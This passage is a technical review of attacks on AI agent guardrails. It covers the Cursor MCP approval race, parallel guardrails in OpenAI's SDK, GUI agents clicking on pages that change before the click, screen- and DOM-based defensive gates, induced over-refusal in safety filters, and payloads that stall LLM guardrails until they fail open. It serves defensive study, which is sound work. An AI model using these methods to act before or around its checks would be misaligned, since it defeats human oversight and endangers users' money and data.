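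An attacker who can't see the agent can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.7% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − exp(−0.7)). As Borisov and colleagues showed with deep directories, an attacker may also be able to widen the window by slowing the operation down. Fusing is a sensible way to reduce accidents, but where someone stands to gain from the race, the write itself has to be conditional on the data being unchanged.

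### An approval tied to a name

Some software checks something once and relies on the result indefinitely, so the race window never closes. Check Point, a security company, found such a window in Cursor in July 2025.

The flaw involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to external tools. A project's MCP configuration file lists each tool server's name, the command that starts it and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve a server the first time it appeared. As Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) explain in *CVE-2025-54136*, Cursor attached that approval to the server's name. If someone later changed the command or its arguments but kept the name, Cursor ran the new command without asking again.

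The attacker needed permission to change files in a repository that the victim shared, and one approval of a harmless entry. The attacker could then run commands on the victim's machine, with the victim's access, each time the victim opened the project. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10 and quotes an advisory in which Cursor said that an attacker could also edit the file directly on the target's machine.

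The user was right to approve the entry, which was harmless at the time. Cursor wrongly assumed that a name would keep referring to the same thing, as xterm did with `/tmp/X`. The attacker did not have to be fast, because *w* in the formula had no upper limit. Even a small daily chance of a harmful change would eventually have become a near certainty.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the fix, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to the configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request. The approval therefore covers the content of the entry.

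Users may approve these extra prompts without much scrutiny, as Anthropic's testers did, and the fix may leave part of the old problem unsolved. A configuration entry can tell Cursor to start a script stored in another file. Editing the script doesn't change the entry, and Charikov and colleagues report new prompts only for changes to the configuration. To cover the script, an approval would also have to include a hash of its contents. Research from the second half of 2026 goes further and binds approvals to the exact effect of an action.

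### Guardrails that run in parallel with the agent

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, an agent can act before the check returns a result, unlike in all the cases so far, where the check came first.

The SDK's "input guardrails" check the user's request, not each proposed action, and stop the run if they find a problem. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for the JavaScript version, these checks start at the same time as the agent by default. By the time a guardrail stops the run, the model "may already have consumed tokens or run tools". Developers can set `runInParallel` to false to make the agent wait until the checks finish.

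OpenAI chose this design for speed. In *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*, the developer rach (2025) proposed changing it in the Python version, and gave the example of a file-managing agent with a guardrail against deleting files. A maintainer closed the proposal because the behaviour was intended. When asked why, the maintainer answered that if a request passes the check, the agent will already have made progress by the time the verdict arrives.

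Timings from different systems give a rough idea of the risk. In Lilienthal and Hong's two logs, the agent only read data until it was ready to make its first write, after about 2.4 seconds in one task and 2.8 in the other. A guardrail that took 2.1 seconds, the *Parallax* evaluator's median, would have stopped both writes with a few tenths of a second to spare. But one *Parallax* check in a hundred took 4.8 seconds or more, which would have been too late to stop either write. An attacker who could double the guardrail's usual time would also get both writes through, so under this design a modest slowdown has the same effect as a fail-open guardrail.

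OpenAI has since narrowed the gap in some cases. Release notes from 2026, copied in NewReleases' *github openai/openai-agents-js v0.4.13*, list a change that makes the JavaScript version wait for parallel input guardrails "before resolving turn", but only in runs that don't stream their output. If resolving a turn includes running its tools, which the notes don't specify, these runs should no longer act before the guardrails finish. For the Python version, NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* lists a fix that stops tools in streamed runs once a guardrail rejection is "known". The fix can't stop a tool that has already run by then.

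Parallel execution remained the default after these changes. Arcjet, which sells a competing product, still quoted that default from OpenAI's documentation in August 2026, along with the warning about tools. As of November 2026, OpenAI's guide to guardrails and human review recommends blocking guardrails when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel guardrails when speed matters more. Its sample code uses the blocking setting, and a developer who leaves that setting out may not get the same protection.

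The SDK also has tool guardrails, which run before each call to the tool they belong to. These are the better place to check actions with lasting effects. They apply to functions that the developer defines, but not to OpenAI's built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files or operating a computer. OpenAI's *ガードレール*, a later Japanese edition of the documentation, adds that handoffs from one agent to another also bypass them. For shell commands, the November guide suggests pausing for approval instead.

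A guardrail can run in parallel with the model and still finish before the agent acts. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* documents a rival library in which a developer may start an input check alongside the model. The model can begin its answer, but the library normally holds back every tool call until the verdict arrives. A blocked request then wastes some tokens but triggers no action, and an allowed request loses little or no time because the check overlaps with the model's work. Compared with OpenAI's default, the agent loses only the risky ability to run tools before the check finishes.

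Running the check before the action still leaves the older race. Pydantic's documentation includes a sample guardrail that keeps an agent from writing files outside its workspace. The guardrail looks up the location of the requested file name and confirms that it is inside the workspace. The tool then looks up the original name again to write the file. If another program on the machine could redirect that name between the two lookups, the agent would write outside the workspace even though the check had passed. This is the same race as the one between `access` and `open`, and checking and writing through one file descriptor would prevent it.

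## Spring 2026: pages and screens that change before the click

Lilienthal and Hong's race condition requires two tool calls, one that reads a record and a later one that relies on it. An agent that operates a website or desktop by clicking can face one within a single step. It captures the screen, the model decides what to click, and several seconds later the click lands on whatever the screen shows by then.

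Suppose the company's agent pays invoices through an accounts website that lists unpaid invoices, each with a "Pay" button. The 900-pound invoice is at the top, and the model decides to click its button. Before it clicks, another invoice arrives, and the page inserts it at the top and pushes the rest down. The agent clicks the same spot, which now holds the new invoice's button, and pays the wrong supplier.

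Combining the two steps in ordinary code, as in the previous section, doesn't work here because the model does the check itself by looking at the screen. A slow guardrail widens the race window here too. In another paper titled *Mind the Gap*, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied Android phones and found that safety measures that make an agent reason for longer gave attackers more time and made their attacks more reliable.

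### Naming a target by place or by element

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the two usual ways for an agent to name its target. Some agents receive only a screenshot and answer with screen coordinates. Others also receive a numbered list of the page's buttons, links and input fields, and answer with an item's number. The list comes from the DOM (Document Object Model), the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's code.

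A click at coordinates goes to whatever is at that point when the click arrives. A reference to an element is more like a Unix file descriptor: it stays attached to the same button if the button moves, and the click usually fails if the button disappears. But if the amount beside the button changes from 900 pounds to 9,000 after the agent checks it, the click still reaches the right button, and the agent makes a payment it would have refused.

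Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a definition that covers both cases. Let *s_c* be the state of the page when the agent checks it, *s_u* its state when the action arrives, and Bind(*a*, *s*) the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The agent is vulnerable when

*s_c* ≠ *s_u* and Bind(*a*, *s_c*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s_u*).

The first condition is often harmless by itself, for example when an advert refreshes in a corner. Software can detect it easily, whereas the second condition depends on what the agent meant. The two defences published that spring mostly test the first, which causes most of their false alarms.

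### Ten browser agents on fourteen pages

Jiang and colleagues built nine web pages that change on a fixed schedule, each with a plain instruction and an automatic test of the outcome. Three pages change their layout, for example when a subscription pop-up covers the link to an article. Four change their data, for example by raising a ticket price from 500 to 700 dollars when the agent was told to pay no more than 600. On the other two, a one-time password or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block bots) expires before the agent can submit it.

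They also included five real sites that change by themselves: the eBay and Amazon home pages, with their rotating promotions; Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, with their live prices; and a Google Sheets document that several people were editing. They then ran ten popular open-source agents on all fourteen. People watched the runs on real sites and stopped any that seemed about to do harm.

The published results follow a simple pattern when regrouped by how the agent specifies its target. Each table cell counts pairs of one agent and one page.

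| What changes | Seven agents that click coordinates | Three agents that name elements |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 35 of 35 pairs failed | 0 of 15 |
| Data | 49 of 49 | 21 of 21 |
| Expiring code or puzzle | 14 of 14 | 6 of 6 |

The agent Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks by coordinates, and it failed on every layout change. This suggests that seeing the structure isn't enough, and that element references protect the other agents because those agents act through them.

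Altogether 125 of the 140 pairs failed, but this rate doesn't measure how often agents go wrong on ordinary pages. Jiang and colleagues chose or built every page because it changes while an agent is thinking. The ticket page also hides the new price after the agent clicks "buy", so the agent has no second chance to notice it. The two expiry tests mainly show that the agents are slow.

On the real sites, 44 of the 50 pairs failed even though nobody was attacking. Only some of these failures were wrong clicks. In 14 of the 20 pairs on the two shopping sites, the agent opened a different promotion from the one it wanted. All 20 pairs on the two price sites failed because the agent reported a price that was already out of date. Anyone who took ten seconds to answer would do the same. All ten agents failed the Google Sheets task, where an entry counts as a failure if it conflicts with someone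 else's edit.

### Recording every change to the page

The defence in *Atomicity for Agents* is a rule-based gate that watches the page while the model thinks:

1. When the agent observes the page, the gate attaches two monitors that browsers already provide. One records elements that appear or disappear, changed text, and changes to selected attributes, such as a link's destination or whether a button is disabled. The other records changes in the size of visible elements.
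2. The monitors keep recording while the model plans.
3. Just before the action, the gate looks at the records. If there are none, the action goes ahead.
4. If there is even one record, the gate cancels the action and alerts the user.

The gate treats any change the monitors are set to record as relevant, whether or not it is related to the pending click. The monitors ignore cosmetic changes such as a new background colour. Because the second monitor reports size, the gate also misses an element that moves without changing size, unless something else on the page changes too.

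Jiang and colleagues added the gate to an OpenAI sample agent and ran each of the fourteen cases ten times, counting a case as a failure if any run went wrong. Every case failed without the gate and none failed with it. Instructing the agent to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, which makes sense because the model doesn't receive the changed page before it acts. The gate added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

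The fall from 100% to 0% is less impressive than it looks, because all fourteen cases involve a change to the page and the gate stops at any change it records. The figure also measures wrong actions avoided, not tasks completed. Yahoo Finance updates its price every few seconds and the agent plans for about ten seconds, so the gate would cancel nearly every attempt on that page. Optimistic concurrency control has the same weakness, but here an ordinary stock ticker is enough to trigger it.

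### A mean gap of 6.51 seconds on the desktop

A month later, *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) examined agents that control a whole computer. Claude Opus 4.6, running an Ubuntu desktop, took an average of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the click. This often-repeated average comes from only ten tasks, with gaps from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds, so the true mean could plausibly lie anywhere between about 4 and 9 seconds. Qian and colleagues found gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds across six Android agents, so the order of magnitude is probably right.

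Xu tested three kinds of change that happen after the screenshot. In the first, a new window appears. In the second, an open but hidden window comes forward and covers the button. In the third, the web page looks the same, but its button now sends the order somewhere else. The table gives the share of clicks that the attacker captured with no defence and, in the last column, the share of Claude's trials in which Xu's defence stopped the click.

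| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus | Stopped by the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New window fills the screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden window covers the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Button changes what it does, not how it looks | 100% | 91.1% | 100% | about 0% |

Smaller new windows captured none of Claude's clicks. A banner in the corner was far from the target, and when a dialog box appeared in the middle of the screen, the agent usually reported that it could not continue. That report is odd if the box appeared only after the screenshot, and a summary table in the paper lists these windows as visible at the time of observation. Some cases in the first row may therefore not be races.

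Qwen scored 0% in the second row because Xu had placed the window where Claude tends to click, and Qwen clicks a few pixels lower. The 100% capture rates in the lower two rows each come from 45 trials, but those trials used only three versions of one checkout page, with 15 runs of each. The trials with full-screen windows covered more varied tasks: deleting a file, running a terminal command and submitting a web form. The paper describes a benchmark of 50 scenarios in five areas of work but reports attack results for only a handful of tasks.

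The attacker in this study can already run programs with the user's permissions, which could often delete files or tamper with the browser without the agent's help. The Android result is more worrying because Android isolates apps from each other. In Qian and colleagues' tests, an app with no sensitive permissions got the agent to send text messages and delete files that the app could not have accessed by itself.

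### Comparing two screenshots

Xu's defence is also a rule-based gate. It needs no access to the page's code, so it works with any program on the screen. At observation it keeps the agent's screenshot and a list of open windows. Just before a click it captures both again and makes three comparisons:

1. It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target in the two screenshots, using a standard measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. A score below 0.92 cancels the click.
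2. It counts the pixels elsewhere on the screen whose brightness has changed noticeably. If they make up more than 0.2% of that area, it cancels the click. On the 1920 by 1080 screen in the study, that is about 4,100 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide.
3. It looks for new windows with a word such as "warning" in the title, and cancels the click if it finds one.

The gate stopped all 135 trials with new windows and all 45 with a hidden window. Xu argues that every layer is necessary, but the published breakdown supports this only for the first two. The first layer caught every hidden window, and the second alone caught every new one. The third caught only dialog boxes that the second had already caught.

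The third class of change left the button's pixels unchanged, so comparing screenshots could not detect it. The gate cancelled one of 45 clicks, and Xu attributes that cancellation to an unrelated browser animation.

### False alarms on ordinary screens

Xu ran the gate 30 times with no attacker and saw no false alarms. That is too few runs to establish a low rate, because a gate that raised a false alarm in one run out of ten would still raise none in 30 runs about 4% of the time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that adverts and other harmless updates will cause unnecessary pauses, but give no rate.

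*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, November 2026) provides better figures. The team rebuilt Xu's gate from its description and tested it without an attacker on 100 tasks from OSWorld, the suite of desktop tasks Xu also used, and 49 tasks on live web pages such as dashboards and games. They were comparing the gate with their own system, so they had no particular reason to make it look good.

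When an unprotected agent did the desktop tasks, something on the screen changed before 17.4% of steps, but the area around the target changed before only 1.2% of actions that had a target. The gate cancelled 3.5 clicks per 100 steps. If target areas changed about as often in the runs with the gate, at most a third of the cancelled clicks were aimed at something that had changed. Some of the others may still have been worth cancelling, since a price can change some distance from the "buy" button.

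On the desktop these cancellations did little harm. The agent completed 67.3% of tasks with the gate and 66.3% without it. With the gate, its success fell from 39.5% to 33.3% on live pages and from 70.4% to 51.9% on dashboards. A smaller model's success fell less, from 34.7% to 32.0%. The overall differences are not much larger than the variation between runs, but Su and colleagues explain them convincingly. Comparing pixels can't distinguish a routine refresh from a change that makes the click wrong.

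Xu reported a delay of less than 0.1 seconds per check, but the rebuilt version took 1.4 seconds per click on Su and colleagues' machines.

Su and colleagues' own system, NightWatch, replaces the pixel thresholds with a small model that monitors the screen continuously and answers fixed questions, such as whether the target is still there and whether something now covers it. If the answers indicate a serious enough problem, the system cancels the click. It can also interrupt the main model while it is reasoning. The agent completed 44.2% of the live-page tasks with NightWatch. When only the last check before the click was switched off, success fell to 36.1%, and the share of actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. This is good evidence that checking just before the action is worthwhile, provided the check can recognise harmless changes.

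No one attacked NightWatch in these tests. It cancels at most two clicks per step so that a constantly changing page can't hold up the agent forever, but this rule might not suit a payment system. The third click presumably goes through whatever the model detects, so NightWatch would fail open on such a page.

### What to do with a cancelled click

Cancelling a click protects the user from that click but leaves the task unfinished. The obvious way to continue is to take a new screenshot and ask the model again, which opens another gap between screenshot and click, as long as the first.

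Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, tested an agent's clicks on a balloon drifting across the screen. At 2 pixels per second, the agent's original click hit the balloon in all 100 trials. Restarting the model when the balloon moved made it miss all 100, because the second decision took so long that the balloon had moved again. At 4 pixels per second, both the original and restarted clicks missed every time. Keeping the decision but replacing the coordinates with the balloon's latest position hit every time and added about a thousandth of a second. When the screen changed once and then stayed still, restarting hit 99 times in 100.

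On the accounts website, this suggests that the agent should follow the 900-pound invoice down the list and click its button there. But Chen and Wang wrote separate update rules for each task and tested them without an attacker. An update rule for invoices would have to check that the invoice was still the same one, and stop if the amount had changed, because the agent would then need to make a new decision rather than just update the position of its click.

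### The window after the last comparison

Chen and Wang also distinguish changes made before the software commits to an action from changes made afterwards. No check can take account of a change made after the commitment, so checking just before the click shortens the race window but doesn't close it.

Jiang and colleagues measured a remaining window of about 0.13 seconds. The window exists partly because the automation software sends the check and the click to the browser as separate commands. Browsers also deliver change records with a slight delay, so a change made just before the check may not have reached the monitor yet.

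They estimated an attacker's chance of hitting this window with a simple model. Suppose the agent's planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between *a* and *b* seconds, and the window after it lasts *w* seconds. An attacker who can't see the agent picks one moment to change the page. The change succeeds only if planning ended within the *w* seconds before that moment, so the best possible chance is

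*w* / (*b* − *a*).

With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds and *w* = 0.13, that is 2.6%. In trials the attacker succeeded much less often: 2 times in 1,000 when the change came at a fixed moment and 3 times in 1,000 when it came at a random one. Jiang and colleagues point out that real planning times don't stay within fixed limits. But the range of planning times would have to be about 40 to 65 seconds wide to explain the whole difference, so the usable window was probably shorter than 0.13 seconds.

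Jiang and colleagues conclude that exploitation is impractical. That seems fair for a single agent and a single visit. But if a thousand such agents visited a page, it could still redirect two or three of them on average, which might be enough if each one is making a payment. The result also depends on the attacker being unable to tell when the check happens. Borisov and colleagues defeated the repeated checks on Unix partly because they could see each call begin, and the browser trials included no attacker with a comparable signal.

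Nobody has published a measurement of this kind for the desktop gate. The gate misses any change after the second screenshot, and if a check takes 1.4 seconds, as it did for Su and colleagues, that screenshot could be quite old when the click lands. Xu's attacker also runs on the same machine and might be able to slow the check down. Running an LLM guardrail after the screen comparison, rather than before it, adds about two seconds in which the screen can change unnoticed.

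A browser could guard against these changes better than an outside program. Jiang and colleagues propose that an agent attach a condition to its click, such as the identity and position of the intended button, and that the browser carry out the click only if the condition still holds. Alternatively, the browser could briefly freeze the part of the page around the target. Chromium, the open-source project on which Google Chrome is built, already has a check of this general kind. Its code for agents stores the page content that the agent last observed "for TOCTOU check". Its click tool looks up the target again and refuses to click a disabled control, and its test files include one for pop-ups that appear between the agent's observation and its click. The code alone doesn't show how much of that interval these checks cover.

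### Changes that leave no trace on the screen

A comparison made at the instant of the click can still miss changes in anything it doesn't compare. *Tactile* (2026), which proposes a different way for agents to operate software, notes that a screenshot usually doesn't record whether a control is enabled, selected or ready to respond. Xu's third class of change is the extreme case, in which a button looks identical before and after the change but does something different.

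Each of the two gates can catch some changes that the other misses. A monitor inside the page can record a changed link that no screenshot would show, and a screenshot can show another program's window, which the page monitor can't detect. Xu recommends checking both the screen and the page's structure, but neither study tested the combination.

Jiang and colleagues suggest a further check after the action, using a language model to assess from the resulting page whether the step did what the agent intended. This adds another model call to every step, and the model may be wrong. The check could catch a click that opened the wrong article, and the agent could then go back, but it would detect a payment to the wrong supplier only after the money had gone.

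Some changes never reach the user's computer. If the manager withdraws her approval in the company's database and the accounts page doesn't refresh, the button, its code and the pixels around it stay the same, so both gates would let the click through. Only the service that receives the payment request can compare it with the current approval.

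## June 2026: guardrails kept reasoning until they stopped protecting

Denial-of-service attacks prevent a guardrail from returning a usable verdict, whereas race-condition attacks invalidate a verdict it has already returned. The first denial-of-service attacks made safety filters refuse harmless requests. In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues made LLM guardrails write far more analysis than needed, which could keep an agent waiting for minutes.

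### Filters that refuse harmless requests

*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first released in 2024) describes an attack that makes safety filters block harmless requests, whereas most attacks try to get harmful content past them. In the main experiment, the attacker can alter a prompt template, the stored text that a user's software adds to every request. Adding about 30 characters to the template made Llama Guard 3 reject more than 97% of harmless requests on subjects such as mathematics and programming.

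Llama Guard became more vulnerable with each version. When the addition was placed at random in the request, the first version rejected 53.5% of harmless requests, the second 79.6% and the third 83.5%. GPT-4o refused at most 15.5%. The researchers could use Llama Guard's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but not GPT-4o's. That explains only part of the difference, because Llama Guard 3 still rejected between 51% and 87% of harmless requests when they worked without its weights. They attribute GPT-4o's lower rate to its reasoning, which is doubtful, since GPT-4o normally answers without a separate reasoning stage. With two of the defences they tried, the filters caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests even when nobody was attacking.

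This attacker needs a way into the victim's software, and someone with that access could often do worse. Later attacks need less access. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that look up documents before they answer. The attacker has to guess each question in advance, but only needs to add one document per question to a collection that accepts public contributions. Even after a filter had screened the new documents, nine language models refused an average of 62.1% of harmless questions. GPT-5.2 refused between 68% and 76%, depending on the set of questions. Some older methods had become much less effective. One blocked 74.8% of questions on Llama 3 8B but only 5.6% on GPT-5.2.

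Images can have the same effect. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, made changes to harmless photographs that were too small for people to notice. On one set of images, four guard models rejected 76% to 86% of ordinary requests that included an altered image. Images made for one model fooled another less than 4% of the time, so an attacker needs the target guardrail's weights. Compressing the images first, as many services already do, lowered the attack's success rate on Llama Guard only from 78.4% to 71.2%.

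The June 2026 attack delays the agent before any verdict arrives, so unlike the other attacks, it does not depend on a wrong verdict.

### Why a short text can cause long work

The time an LLM guardrail takes is roughly

*a* + *bn*,

where *a* is the time to read the input, *n* the number of tokens the model writes and *b* the time per token. Reading is fast because the hardware processes many input tokens at once, but the model has to write its tokens one after another. For a classifier such as Llama Guard, *n* hardly varies. An LLM guardrail writes until it produces a token that marks the end, and nobody knows beforehand when that will be.

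Zhou and colleagues report that ShieldAgent, a guardrail for desktop agents, normally wrote 504 tokens in 12.4 seconds. Under attack, it wrote 9,284 tokens in 178.6 seconds, which is about 18 times as many tokens and 14 times as long.

Limiting input size worked against the hash-table attack of 2003 but gives much less protection here. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, about 800 characters of planted text led to more than 50,000 characters of analysis.

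This happens because a language model receives its instructions and the material it must judge as one stream of text. Developers tell an LLM guardrail to work through risks and evidence before deciding, and they choose models that follow such instructions closely. If the model treats something in the document as part of these instructions, it has more to work through. It can also get stuck in a loop. In the cases where it did, the model ended up mostly repeating a format. It attended 9.6 times as strongly to headings in its own earlier output, and its uncertainty about the next token was half the normal level.

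A guardrail that didn't write an analysis would avoid the problem and might lose little accuracy. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small language model twice on the same examples, once to reason before its verdict and once to give only the verdict. The two versions scored 81.35 and 81.42 out of 100 on a standard measure that combines missed harms with false alarms. A model a third of the size, which reads the text once and writes nothing, scored 82.90. When Na made a reasoning guardrail write its analysis again, the majority verdict changed on about 5% of inputs.

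Na estimates that dropping the analysis cuts computation about a hundredfold. The formula overstates the reduction because it counts a full rereading of the input for every token written, while servers normally store their earlier work. The accuracy result is also limited to tests of whether a chat message or reply is harmful, and the small model reads at most 512 tokens. Checking an invoice against the user's request, a long PDF and company policy is a different task, and Na acknowledges that the current tests may be too easy for reasoning to improve accuracy.

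### Thirteen to 63 times as much analysis

Zhou and colleagues developed their payloads on one open model, TS-Guard-8B, and tested them on eight guardrail models, using scenarios from three existing collections of agent tasks. They compared the length of each model's analysis of an attack with the length of its analysis of a harmless input of similar size. The table shows the range of results for each model across six combinations of attack method and task collection.

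| Guardrail model | Amplification | Longest analysis (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard-8B | 39.9 to 50.2 | 47,736 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.0 to 26.3 | 521,697 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.5 to 63.4 | 80,803 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.4 to 24.0 | 38,644 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 13.2 to 33.8 | 56,117 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.5 to 27.7 | 61,981 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.4 to 24.4 | 19,987 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.8 to 23.9 | 28,872 |

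The effect is large and appears in every model, including three whose weights are secret. Zhou and colleagues write that the payloads carried over to eight additional models, but one of those is TS-Guard-8B itself, so the correct number is seven.

The ratios are a poor guide to waiting time. Qwen3.5-9B writes about 20,000 characters even on harmless input, so it produced by far the longest analysis, 26 times as long as GPT-4o-mini's, despite a middling ratio. Five of the eight models also fell into loops that would have continued without an output limit, so the ratios for those runs partly reflect where the limit was set.

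Six earlier denial-of-service methods lengthened the guardrail's analysis by at most 1.2 times, compared with 27.7 times for the new attack. The earlier methods were designed for models that answer users' questions, whereas a guardrail tends to inspect an unrelated puzzle in a document rather than solve it. Zhou and colleagues ran the comparison only on Claude 3.5 Haiku with one set of guardrail instructions, and they had to rebuild two of the earlier methods, partly because the code was unavailable. The results are good evidence that the new attack is far stronger on that model, but the older methods might do better on others.

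Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024 and were old by the time of the study. The table includes neither Claude Code's current classifier model nor Cursor's. No independent team appears to have published a replication by November 2026.

### Tests on coding and desktop agents

Zhou and colleagues then attacked guardrails in four kinds of working agent. In the coding agent, OpenHands, the same model proposes an action and rates its risk. Payloads multiplied the number of reasoning tokens by an average of 25.9 when placed in a project's README file (its introductory document), 11.9 in a configuration file and 5.5 in a code comment. Zhou and colleagues describe 20 tasks, but their results table shows only three for each location, so these averages may rest on very few runs.

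A poisoned README stays in the project and can slow every later session, including those of other developers. The README and configuration payloads also made the model wrongly rate actions as high or medium risk, which would have blocked legitimate work. Without the attack, it rated no actions as high-risk.

According to Zhou and colleagues, the README attack raises the time spent on security checks in one coding task from about 138 seconds to more than 59 minutes. Nobody seems to have timed such a task. The figure matches a projection from averages:

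15 actions × 9.2 seconds × 25.9 ≈ 3,570 seconds, or 59.6 minutes.

This assumes that the whole 9.2 seconds grows with the number of reasoning tokens. But the model normally wrote only 84 of them per action, which shouldn't take nine seconds. At 50 tokens a second, roughly ShieldAgent's speed, the extra reasoning would add about 42 seconds per action. The total would be nearer 13 minutes, which would still be a serious delay.

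ShieldAgent, the desktop guardrail, makes three checks before each action, so one piece of planted text enters all three. Its developers had trained it to give short answers, and it normally stopped after about 170 tokens per check. Zhou and colleagues got the 18-fold increase by making it continue past the point where it would have stopped. The attacker they describe can't change how the guardrail's server runs, so this result seems to need more power than that attacker has. Training for brevity gave some protection against planted text alone.

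### How one document delays other agents

The multi-agent test used LangGraph, a framework in which several agents pass work to one another. A guardrail running on Qwen3.5-Flash checked their messages. The largest delay in the study occurred in this test, when a single check took 730.8 seconds, 148 times its normal duration.

That case was exceptional even among payloads in messages between agents, where the average delay was 8.0 times the normal one. If that average covers all 25 tasks in the test, the other 24 averaged only about 2.2 times the normal delay. Token use rose by a factor of 12.3 on healthcare tasks but only 1.3 on legal ones, though with about five tasks per subject, a few extreme runs could account for much of the difference.

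The way agents share work can multiply the delay. In one arrangement, an agent that collected documents passed its findings to three specialists, so one poisoned document set off three checks. In another, four agents worked in sequence with a check at each handoff, and the delays added up. Agents that rewrote the text before passing it on didn't reliably remove the danger, and in one case the rewriting made the guardrail's analysis grow from 135 characters to 20,425.

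In a third arrangement, four agents shared one guardrail that handled a single request at a time, so a long check held up the quick ones behind it. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking. One poisoned agent used more than 12 minutes of guardrail time. The others waited 113 to 146 seconds, and their throughput (the work completed in a given time) fell by 23.3%.

Zhou and colleagues write of "paralyzing the entire system", which overstates a loss of less than a quarter. The waits are surprisingly short if a single check occupied the guardrail for 12 minutes. Perhaps the poisoned agent's time was spread over several checks, with other agents' requests in between. A steady supply of poisoned documents would probably do more damage, but Zhou and colleagues report no such test.

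### Ten shopping tasks and a 30-second limit

The web experiment tested what happens when a guardrail runs out of time. Zhou and colleagues built a ten-page online shop and gave an agent ten tasks, such as searching for a product, adding it to the basket and checking out. WebGuard, an LLM guardrail for browser agents, checked each action. The payload was in text that the guardrail could read but human visitors couldn't see. The researchers ran the tasks on the clean site, then under attack with three settings: no time limit, a 30-second limit after which unchecked actions went ahead (fail-open), and a 30-second limit after which they were blocked (fail-closed).

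| Condition | Tasks completed | Time per step | Tokens per task | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.28 seconds | 793 | 0 |
| Attack, no limit | 4 of 10 | 35.28 seconds | 31,203 | 5 |
| Attack, fail-open | 6 of 10 | 22.30 seconds | 2,409 | 17 |
| Attack, fail-closed | 3 of 10 | 57.51 seconds | 5,644 | 34 |

With the fail-open limit, the agent completed one more task than on the clean site. Zhou and colleagues explain that the payload also makes the guardrail mistakenly block legitimate actions, so skipping the check helps the agent finish. That may be right, but a difference of one task in ten could easily be chance. Even the gap between six tasks and three is weak evidence that the timeout setting matters. If the setting did not affect completion and the runs were independent, a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time.

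The counts of individual actions are more convincing. Under the fail-closed limit, the guardrail timed out on 34 of 55 actions, and the system blocked all 34. Under the fail-open limit, the agent completed the checkout in 11 steps, 10 of which went ahead after the guardrail timed out. Zhou and colleagues report that the agent entered payment details and submitted the order without review.

The table lists five timeouts for the condition with no time limit, so some other limit must have applied. It also lists an average of 57.51 seconds per step under the 30-second fail-closed limit. Repeated attempts might explain the higher average, but Zhou and colleagues don't say. The time column is therefore less reliable than the counts.

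The most dramatic result in this experiment was a 131-fold delay on the checkout task when no limit applied. The task took 1,310.8 seconds in total over 15 steps, or about 87 seconds per step, although Zhou and colleagues compare the delay to a guardrail call that takes 21 minutes instead of 10 seconds. The normal 10 seconds must also be a task total, because an ordinary step took 1.28 seconds. The delay per step was therefore about 68-fold, and the agent seems to have needed roughly twice as many steps as usual.

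The same task used more than half of the tokens in that condition, 168,045 out of roughly 312,000. The other nine tasks averaged about 16,000 tokens each, around 20 times the normal amount. That twentyfold increase is probably a better estimate of this payload's effect on an ordinary task than the reported 39-fold average or the 131-fold delay.

### Choosing between lost safety and lost service

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins either way, because failing open loses safety and failing closed loses service.

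That conclusion treats the two losses as equal, but for many actions they aren't. The company can make a late payment the next morning, but may never recover money sent to a fraudster. Whether the guardrail fails open or closed also changes who gains from an attack. A dishonest supplier who stalls a fail-open guardrail may get an unapproved invoice paid, but stalling a fail-closed one blocks the supplier's own payment. A competitor or a vandal could still want to stop the company's payments, especially when many agents share the guardrail.

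The experiments show that failing open removes the review, but they give little evidence of resulting harm. The checkout in the web test was a purchase the user had asked for. In discussing defences, Zhou and colleagues say that the LangGraph guardrail passed malicious content it would normally have blocked after it used up its token allowance. They give no count, and elsewhere they call this outcome a plausible consequence of fail-open designs rather than a separate claim. A guardrail that allows whatever it hasn't finished checking will sooner or later allow something harmful, but how often an attacker could arrange this remains unmeasured.

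Blocking every action when a guardrail fails can also be dangerous. A robot arm that is pressing on someone, for example, shouldn't have to wait for a stalled guardrail before it lets go. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, blocks ordinary actions when the check fails, and acknowledges that this reduces availability. Operators can approve actions from a short list in advance, each under its own narrow conditions. The list includes stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. Every command to the motors must also pass through the guardrail, so that a crash can't let commands bypass it.

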